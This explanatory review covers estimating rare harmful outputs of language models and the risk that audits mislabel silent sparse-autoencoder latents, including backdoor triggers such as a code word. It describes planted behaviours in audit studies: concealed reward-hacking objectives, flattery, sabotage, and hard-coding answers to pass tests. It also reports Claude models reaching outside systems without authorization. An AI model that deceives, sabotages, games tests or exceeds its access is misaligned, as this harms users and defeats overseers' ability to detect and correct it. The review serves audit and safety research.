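In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer more efficiently, they created an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations, and used it as the proposal distribution for importance sampling. They mixed in some of the original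 model's token probabilities so that the proposal could produce every answer the original could. At probabilities around $10^{-4}$, this method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Yang and colleagues estimate much smaller probabilities, down to $10^{-9}$. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while limiting how far it drifts from the original so that the importance weights stay stable. For the rarest events in their simplest test, in which a certain token has to appear, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. The estimates were still rough. For events below $10^{-7}$ on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. They used small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because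 checking the method requires a huge number of samples.

| Study | What varies | Models | Rarest probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Input | 1 to 4 layers | $10^{-9}$ |
| Angell and colleagues | Output for a fixed prompt | 1 to 14 billion parameters | About $10^{-4}$ where plain sampling could check them |
| Yang and colleagues | Output for a fixed prompt | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | $10^{-9}$ |
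| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt | Open models up to 30 billion parameters; GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About $2\times10^{-4}$ |

A very low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence that the probability is also low for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword the harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from $5\times10^{-12}$ to 0.15%.

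### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how bad the worst prompt will be once a model receives many more prompts than its developer tested. For each test prompt, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. This helps identify riskier prompts even if the behavior never occurs in testing. Prompts with elicitation probabilities of 0.1% and 0.0001% would both usually get a harmless answer, but the first is a thousand times more likely to elicit the behavior.

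Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. It is roughly what a developer should expect from the worst of $n$ prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p_{\text{elicit}}),$$

and assume that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that the maximum of many random values can approach. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score $\psi$ is then a straight line, $a\psi+b$. The score exceeded by one prompt in $n$ satisfies $\ln(1/n)=aQ_\psi(n)+b$, so

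$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad -\ln Q_p(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

(The paper prints the first formula with the sign of $b$ reversed.) They fit $a$ (which is negative) and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line.

For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-5}$. Then $-\ln Q_p$ falls by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. If it falls by a sixth again with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the worst of 100,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 0.03%.

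Jones and colleagues compared this with a simpler forecast that fits a log-normal distribution to $-\ln p_{\text{elicit}}$ for all the test prompts, not just the most extreme. They tested both on prompts asking Claude models about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on system prompts that might lead Claude to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The errors below are average distances in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means off by a factor of ten.

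| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

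The Gumbel forecast was better in every row. It also underestimated the highest risk for dangerous substances only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. This makes sense because the log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which may be a poor guide to the worst ones. But some Gumbel forecasts were very wrong. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7, the rest were typically off by a factor of more than 3,000.

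Most of the tests about dangerous substances measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which a single model run can compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%, and was correct 75% of the time.

The forecast can fail because its line is based on ten points, and a different test set may give a different line. The test set may also be too small to include the part of the tail where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. This assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or people start using it for new tasks. They checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test set, whereas a popular model receives billions.

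### Using these methods on silent latents

No published study appears to have applied importance sampling, multilevel splitting or extreme-value forecasting to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The closest work is *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, which gives a Gaussian formula for silent latents, but the formula describes only untrained latents.

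Latents are easier to score than harmful answers because every latent already has a pre-activation. Jailbreaks have no natural score, so *SCARCE* has to learn one from data. For a fixed threshold, the auditor can use $\pi_i(x)-\theta_i$, and for TopK, the distance from the pre-activation to the lowest one that still fires. The latent's value after the activation rule would not work because it is zero for every input in the window, so all inputs would tie.

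Not all the methods are useful, though. With a fixed threshold, whether a latent fires depends only on the component of the activation vector along its encoder direction. If the auditor used QLD to split the vectors along that direction, exchanging the remainders would not change any score, so the $n^2$ artificial vectors would give the same estimate as the $n$ real ones. Splitting in activation space also adds little. If the fitted distribution is Gaussian, the probability of firing follows directly from the mean and standard deviation of the latent's scores, and the estimate's accuracy depends on whether real scores have a Gaussian tail.

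Splitting the text itself is more promising. The auditor would start with ordinary invoices, keep those that bring the latent closest to its threshold, replace some words, and repeat. The replacements have to keep the text realistic, and the calculation requires each text's probability. A language model can provide these probabilities, but the result is then the latent's firing rate on text generated by that language model, which may differ from the firm's invoices.

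Jones and colleagues' forecast can be applied to a latent by replacing the elicitation probability with the latent's highest pre-activation in each document. The replacement is needed because a latent either fires on a given document or does not, so there is no elicitation probability to measure. Suppose the highest pre-activation comes within 4 units of the firing threshold in one document in 1,000 and within 3 units in one in 10,000. If each further tenfold drop in frequency brings it one unit closer, the latent should fire in about one document in 10 million. If the highest pre-activations follow a Gaussian distribution, this forecast is too high, because each tenfold drop then brings a smaller gain than the last.

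An auditor who doesn't want to assume a straight line can estimate the shape of the tail as well. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) describes the three possible shapes: exponential, heavy and bounded. A standard formula covers all of them. If a share $\zeta$ of tokens has a score above some high value $u$, the share above the threshold $\theta$ is about

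$$\zeta\left(1+\xi\,\frac{\theta-u}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. At $\xi=0$ the formula becomes $\zeta e^{-(\theta-u)/\beta}$. If $\xi$ is negative, the scores have an upper limit, and a latent whose threshold lies at or above it never fires on text from that source.

Suppose the auditor fits this formula to the 100 highest scores in 10 million tokens, so $\zeta$ is $10^{-5}$. Suppose also that the threshold is ten scale units above $u$. If the scores are independent, the typical error in $\xi$ is about 0.1.

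| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated density | Firings in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.1$ | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | $4.5\times10^{-10}$ | 450 |
| $0.1$ | $9.8\times10^{-9}$ | 9,800 |

If the best estimate of $\xi$ is zero, all three rows are plausible, so we cannot use the fit to distinguish a dead latent from one that fires thousands of times. A larger window would help by providing more high scores and bringing them closer to the threshold.

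### Triggers that switch on abruptly

More scores do not help if a latent's activations on the concept are not part of the same smooth tail as its other activations. Gao and colleagues noticed that the distribution of a latent's activations often has several peaks, especially in early layers, although they call this anecdotal. A detector for a rare concept could have one peak for ordinary text and another, at much higher activations, for text with the concept.

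Suppose a latent's scores on ordinary text are Gaussian, its threshold is 7 standard deviations above the mean, and the word "marblewick" raises the score by 20 standard deviations. A perfect fit to the ordinary scores predicts that the latent fires on about one token in 780 billion. If the word appears once in a billion tokens, the true density is about 800 times higher. A better fitting method can't fix this, because nearly all windows of 10 million tokens lack the word, and their scores would be the same if the latent did not respond to it.

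Splitting has similar trouble. If the code word consists of the tokens "marble" and "wick", and the language model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a random change to two neighboring tokens produces the word about once in 2.5 billion tries. If "marble" alone already raises the latent's score, splitting can keep the texts that contain it and then look for "wick", which takes about 100,000 tries in total. But if neither token changes the score by itself, splitting can't identify which texts are closer to the code word. A score can guide a search only if it gives informative values before the event happens, and a yes-or-no description of the event doesn't. Yang and colleagues make the same point about language-model outputs.

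Gradients may help where random changes fail, because the pre-activation has a gradient even on text where the latent is inactive. But a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and changing a whole word can have a very different effect. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He argues that examining a model's internals is more promising for such cases than only observing its behavior. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly proposes estimating the probability of a disaster without having to find an input that causes it.

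The auditor might start such an estimate from the weights. If the auditor finds from them that a latent fires only when "wick" follows "marble", the auditor could multiply the frequencies of the two tokens. With frequencies of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, the product is one in 100 billion. Like QLD, this calculation assumes independence, and here the estimate would be too low by a factor of 100 because a supplier who knows the code word writes the two tokens together on purpose. The auditor would still have learned the code word and could test it directly.

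Before relying on any of these methods, the auditor could test them on latents that are known to fire. In a sample of a billion tokens, some latents will fire only a few dozen times. The auditor can take a part of the sample where such a latent does not fire, estimate its density from that part, and compare the estimate with the count from the full sample. The estimates should be far too low for latents with abrupt triggers, which would give some idea of how common such latents are. The test cannot include latents that never fire in the billion tokens, and abrupt triggers may be more common among those.

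## Whether dangerous but rare behaviors could be recorded as absent

Suppose the auditor lists improper payments as "not found", although the invoice model approves every document containing "marblewick". To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs text containing the trigger, a latent that responds to it, and a reason to examine that latent. Researchers have documented cases where each of these was missing, but mostly in work unrelated to dangerous behavior.

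### Where an audit can lose a behavior

A dangerous behavior could be recorded as absent if the text used to look for it never contains its trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) raises this problem for models with backdoors, which are planted behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger. Such a model behaves correctly on nearly all inputs, and standard evaluation sets may not include the trigger. Ordinary business text, for example, would probably not contain the word "marblewick". The trigger can also be an ordinary-looking phrase, such as a statement that the year is 2024.

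Even if the text contains the trigger, the dictionary may have no latent for it. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on a single layer in the middle of the model. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance there, so up to 35% could lie outside the dictionary. Auditors also tend to reuse published dictionaries. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B and examined them with a public dictionary made for the original model. That dictionary could not have learned a latent specifically for a behavior that the original model lacked, although its other latents might respond.

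Researchers can miss an existing latent when they choose which latents to inspect. The sparse-autoencoder tool in *AuditBench* runs 50 general prompts through the model and keeps the 50 strongest latents at each token. A language model then checks whether those latents share a theme, and the tool discards tokens where they don't. This makes the output short enough to read, but a latent that responds only to a trigger would not fire on any of the 50 prompts. By the rule of three, a latent that is silent on all 50 could still fire on up to about 6% of similar prompts.

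Some filters remove rare latents on purpose. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) studies how a small Gemma model represents its role as an assistant and the characters it plays. It drops latents as "sporadic" if they fire in fewer than 40% of samples at the tokens between turns, or fewer than 60% at pronouns. After this and several other filters, 225 of the 31,357 latents active in one layer remain. This filtering suits a study of lasting roles, but an auditor who used the 225 as a list of what the model represents would have no latent for anything that happens in one conversation in a thousand.

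A latent can also pass every filter and get a misleading label. Researchers usually name a latent after the text on which it fires most strongly. The informal post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent typically fires on text unrelated to the bridge. From a rough reading of a graph, the post estimates that the label fits fewer than 10% of the firings. Suppose a latent fires strongly on thousands of texts about glass marbles and more weakly on five invoices with "marblewick". The 20 strongest examples would all be about marbles, and an auditor searching the labels for fraud would skip the latent.

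### Latents left out of automatic labeling

Dictionaries with millions of latents are too large for people to label by hand, so researchers use software that asks a language model to describe each latent from examples of its firings. One example is Delphi, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. One of its developers said that, as far as they knew, Delphi silently excluded all dead latents. A change to log the exclusion more clearly had just been submitted, but the developer did not say whether it had been adopted.

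With better logging, users could see how many latents the software had skipped, but those latents would still have no labels. A method that describes a latent from the text on which it fires cannot describe one that never fires. Skipping latents also affects how a dictionary's quality is reported. If 65% of latents are silent and the software describes 80% of the others accurately, a researcher could correctly report that 80% of the scored latents are interpretable, even though only 28% of all latents in the dictionary have accurate descriptions.

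Many latents that do fire could also go unlabeled. The X-ray study described earlier used 50 examples to write each description. A latent needs a density of about $5\times10^{-6}$ to provide 50 examples in a window of 10 million tokens. In the earlier imaginary dictionary with 12 million latents, an L0 of 300 and no dead latents, 9% were silent over such a window. With the same spread of densities, about two-thirds would fire fewer than 50 times. Requiring 50 examples could therefore remove many more working latents than the rule for dead ones does.

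An auditor can reduce this loss by keeping a separate list of latents with too few examples, with the same details as for silent latents. A later search could then include these latents, even though what they detect would still be unknown.

### Do safety-related latents recur in a larger dictionary?

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed for its one-million-latent dictionary with the list for its 34-million-latent dictionary. Seven had a related latent on the second list, including those for biological weapons and for instructions on making drugs. The other 15, including latents for uranium enrichment, phishing and spying on people without their knowledge, had none. The author concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find a consistent set of features.

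The tally is weak evidence for that conclusion because it compares two published lists rather than the dictionaries themselves. A commenter objected that the lists were not exhaustive and gave 80% odds that the larger dictionary had counterparts for at least some of the 15. The author agreed that the lists might be incomplete, but said some pairs matched so well that Anthropic was unlikely to have found them by checking latents at random.

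Anthropic could settle the question by running text that makes one of the 15 latents fire through the larger dictionary and recording which latents fire there. If none fires specifically on phishing, for example, the larger dictionary may have split the concept into narrower latents or lost it. The tally cannot show that any of the 15 became dead latents, because it omits densities and activations for the missing counterparts.

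An auditor who searched only the published labels for the larger dictionary would find no latent for phishing, and could miss one that Anthropic had not published.

### From an audit sample to a trillion tokens

As calculated earlier, a chosen latent that stays silent for 10 million independent tokens could still fire 300,000 times in a trillion. Firings usually cluster, but the result is similar for documents. If the auditor samples $D$ documents and the deployed model later reads $N$ documents from the same source, silence leaves room for up to about

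$$\frac{3N}{D}$$

documents on which the latent fires.

The table applies this to a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, or a trillion tokens in total. The last column assumes that "marblewick" appears once per billion tokens and at most once per document, so 1,000 documents contain it.

| Documents sampled | Tokens sampled | Documents that could still activate the latent | Chance that the sample contains "marblewick" |
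|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 million | 300,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 3 | over 99.9% |

To limit the expected number of documents on which the latent fires to three, the auditor would have to sample as much text as the model will read in use. With the smallest sample, a bound that holds for all 33.5 million latents in a large dictionary at once would allow the latent to fire on about two million documents instead of 300,000. Most of these firings could be harmless, for example if the latent also responds to news about fraud. But the auditor cannot rule out 1,000 improper payments just because the latent never fired in the sample.

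Searching selected text can be far more efficient than sampling at random, but it can miss cases outside the selection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example that did not involve sparse autoencoders. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan left out another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

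Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of sources. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At that rate, a random sample of 141,000 transcripts would have had only about a 0.1% chance of containing one. Anthropic had found three of the incidents by choosing transcripts likely to involve internet access, but missed the fourth because it didn't fully know which tests had access.

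### Common features and direct prompts

A behavior with a rare trigger can use common features. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking and flattery, and showed that changing the values of such latents changed what Claude wrote. A model that deceives users only in an unusual situation might use the same features it uses to write about deception in a novel. The latents for those features would then fire often in ordinary text, so no one would classify them as dead.

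The auditor could monitor such a latent without knowing the trigger. Suppose it fires in one document in 1,000, mostly in fiction and news, and always fires when the model deceives its user, which happens in one document in a million. The auditor would have to read about 1,000 flagged documents to find each case of deception, instead of about a million random ones. That is still a lot of reading, but another language model could do most of it.

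Whether this works depends on how the dangerous case differs inside the model. The invoice model might approve a "marblewick" payment using the same latents it uses for a valid one, with no sign of deception. Every latent involved could then be common and correctly labeled without revealing the problem.

Auditors can also supply a concept themselves. If they worry about nerve agents, they can write 50 prompts about them instead of waiting for the subject to come up in web text. If a chosen latent fires on none of the prompts, it probably fires on fewer than about 6% of similar prompts. The general prompts in *AuditBench* gave the same percentage, but only for general prompts, few of which might mention the concept. Random sampling would need about 50 billion tokens to provide as many examples of a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

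Targeted prompts can also help find the right latent. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes a system where an AI agent writes sets of prompts, compares the activations they produce, and retrieves latents that separate the sets and have a coherent meaning. Another agent proposes competing descriptions of a latent and tests them on new prompts. Prompts written to test a possible meaning of a silent latent could make it fire, and anyone could then check the result.

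If the auditor has the trigger and a clean copy of the model, the search is even easier. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs the same prompts, with the trigger included, through a clean model and a backdoored one, then selects the latents whose values differ most between the two. Latents that never fire in ordinary text can show up in this comparison, but the auditor must already have the trigger, and finding it is a large part of the problem.

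How easily an auditor can find a trigger depends on the type of trigger. To check whether a model behaves differently in a particular year, the auditor could run 100 prompts for each of 30 years, or 3,000 prompts. To check for a code word, the auditor could place each of 100,000 dictionary words in a 1,000-token invoice, which takes 100 million tokens. This search would still miss "Marblewick", which is not in a dictionary. The argument for direct prompting is therefore strongest for dangers that people can name in advance, such as help with weapons, and weakest for arbitrary triggers.

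### Audits of planted behaviors

Researchers test audits by training a model to misbehave, then asking people or AI agents to find the behavior without telling them what it is. In the best-known example, Marks and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the objective. Each team's result reflects every method it tried, so the success rate alone does not show how much sparse autoencoders contributed.

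*AuditBench* measures the value of each tool separately. It contains 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviors and four training methods. The behaviors include constant flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. All the models were trained not to admit to their behavior. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

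The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone. Adding the sparse autoencoder helped little for any of the four kinds of training. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many openings, which the model under study then continued as plain text.

The sparse autoencoder did help with one behavior that appears only in certain contexts. Some models expressed doubt about AI regulation when discussing particular laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. If the tool made no difference, a single comparison would show a gain this large less than 1% of the time. However, Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example from many cases, and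 three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 investigations.

This case supports the argument about common features. The latents fired on general prompts and came from a dictionary made for the original model, so the auditor did not need a latent specific to the planted behavior. But the planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations.

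Another behavior is closer to the "marblewick" problem. These models gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the tools that examine a model's internals helped. The agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated employees of different companies.

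Here the auditing tools obtained the trigger from the model without first finding a latent for it. The result does not show why the sparse autoencoder failed. A relevant latent could have been inactive on the 50 general prompts, missing from the dictionary, or present in the output but overlooked.

In a third case, the agent missed the behavior even though the sparse autoencoder produced relevant latents. The models had learned to pass impossible programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. One latent responded to input and output formats in programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding instead of checking for this kind of cheating. An auditor can therefore record a behavior as absent even when a live, correctly labeled latent is relevant to it.

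Evidence can also disappear when someone summarizes the results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release model audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts using about 700 instructions. A human auditor then read the agent's reports and the most suspicious transcripts, and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

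The agent's summary and average scores alone were enough to identify only one saboteur. The agent had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but its summary did not mention this evidence, and the averages did not noticeably change. The benign models in the test also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

An average can hide such cases. Suppose 21 of 2,100 transcripts contain sabotage and score 9 out of 10, while the others average 3. The sabotage raises the overall average by only 0.06. If scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, random variation between two models' averages is about 0.08, so the increase is too small to notice. Sorting the transcripts by score would still put many of the 21 near the top. Average activations can hide a rare latent in the same way.

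Treutlein and colleagues found that their saboteur models did little or no extra harm on most coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic and would be hard to tell from benign models without relevant prompts. The audit succeeded partly because the agent created realistic tasks of the right kind. It also helped that the sabotage was overt and sometimes spread to other coding tasks, so the result may not carry over to subtler or more specific behaviors.

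*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. The table compares these audits, but the success rates depend on how hard each behavior was to find.

| Audit | Planted behavior | Method | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One hidden objective | Human teams with auditing tools | 3 of 4 teams |
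| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | 10 behaviors | Agent with parallel conversations | 7 of 10 behaviors |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 saboteurs among 5 models | Agent alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | The same models | Agent and human | 3 of 3 saboteurs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviors in 56 models | Agent with chat alone | 35.5% of investigations |
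| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same models | Chat and the best added tool | 58.0% of investigations |

The success rate in the second row is based on only 10 planted behaviors, so its 95% interval is 35% to 93%, even if those 10 were a random sample of behaviors. None of these experiments was designed to measure what happens to silent latents. They show that audits can find planted behaviors without a complete dictionary and can miss them for reasons unrelated to dead latents.

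### Latents compared with linear probes

A linear probe is another way to detect a concept in a model's activations. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept and train a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight and adds the results. A sparse-autoencoder probe does the same with the values of the latents. In the notation used earlier, the two scores are

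$$w\cdot x+b \qquad\text{and}\qquad v\cdot f(x)+c.$$

The probe trained on $x$ can use a direction for which the dictionary has no latent. The probe trained on latent values cannot learn from a latent that is silent on all its training examples, so it can detect the concept only through latents that do fire. Because the latent values are computed from $x$, they cannot contain information about the concept that $x$ lacks. They may still make the concept easier to learn from a few examples if one latent already matches it well.

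*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probes using latents generalized poorly to data unlike their training examples. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because harmful requests in actual use may differ from the auditor's examples. Evidence from other studies is mixed. On an artificial dataset about biological weapons, probes that combined latents from several tokens sometimes did better than ordinary probes. Gallifant and colleagues also reported better results from latents when they combined tokens and used all the latents at once.

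A limited literature search found no other comparison of probes on harmful intent. A bioweapons dataset tests whether a probe detects the topic more than whether it detects the intent, because a biology student and an attacker may use many of the same words. This leaves little basis for saying which kind of probe would better detect a rare harmful request.

Linear probes can reduce the risk of relying on an incomplete dictionary, but only for concepts the auditor can supply examples of. To train a probe for "marblewick", the auditor would need documents containing the word. A more general probe for deception or fraud would not need the word, but it would work only if the model represents the "marblewick" case similarly to the probe's training examples.

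### What developers and outside evaluators conclude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unknown misalignment. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behavior broadly, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in certain situations, as in the invoice model. The report argues that severe, unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but for the context-dependent kind it argues instead that the expected harm is low. It also lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

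Good results on ordinary prompts are much better evidence about common problems than about rare ones, because a sample can easily miss rare cases.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

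Jurkovic and colleagues saw some examples that are not in the public report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

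The review judges Anthropic's overall case and does not test sparse autoencoders or how the company handles silent latents. It is still relevant to the auditor's report, because if evaluators doubt that the combined methods would reveal a higher risk, a latent's silence alone cannot rule that risk out. Barez and colleagues likewise caution that safety guarantees based on a partial understanding of a model may fail without warning.

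### No known case of a dangerous latent labeled dead

A limited literature search found no case in which researchers labeled a latent dead and later discovered that it detected a dangerous behavior. The evidence for each step comes from different models and studies, so it is an inference that all of the steps could happen to one dangerous behavior. The inference is reasonable because nothing about a dangerous concept prevents its latent from being rare, but no one has measured how often this happens.

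The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that auditors never mistake a rare dangerous behavior for an absent one, because they seldom return to latents they have labeled dead. To document a case, they would have to keep the original weights, find text that makes the latent fire, and show that it responds to something dangerous. Developers can replace silent latents during training instead of investigating them.

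Researchers could test this by training a model to approve payments when it sees a made-up word, then training a sparse autoencoder on text in which one token in a million is that word. The word would appear about 8,000 times in 8 billion training tokens. If the relation that Templeton and colleagues found holds here, a dictionary with about a million live latents would have an even chance of including one for the word. The researchers could then count how often each latent fires on a sample of 100,000 tokens from the same text. About 90% of such samples would not contain the word, so a working latent for it would probably look dead.

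Next, they would run 50 invoices through the model twice, once with the word and once without it. If a previously silent latent fires only on the invoices with the word, the usual count has misclassified it as dead. Setting that latent's value to zero would show whether the behavior depends on it. If no silent latent responds, the dictionary may lack a latent for the word, or common latents may represent it together. The researchers should repeat the test with and without methods that revive dead latents, because those methods might overwrite a latent that detects the word during training.

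One trigger would be enough to show that the mistake can happen, but estimating how often it happens would take many more. If researchers tested 20 independent triggers and misclassified none of the latents, the error rate for similar triggers could still be as high as 14%.
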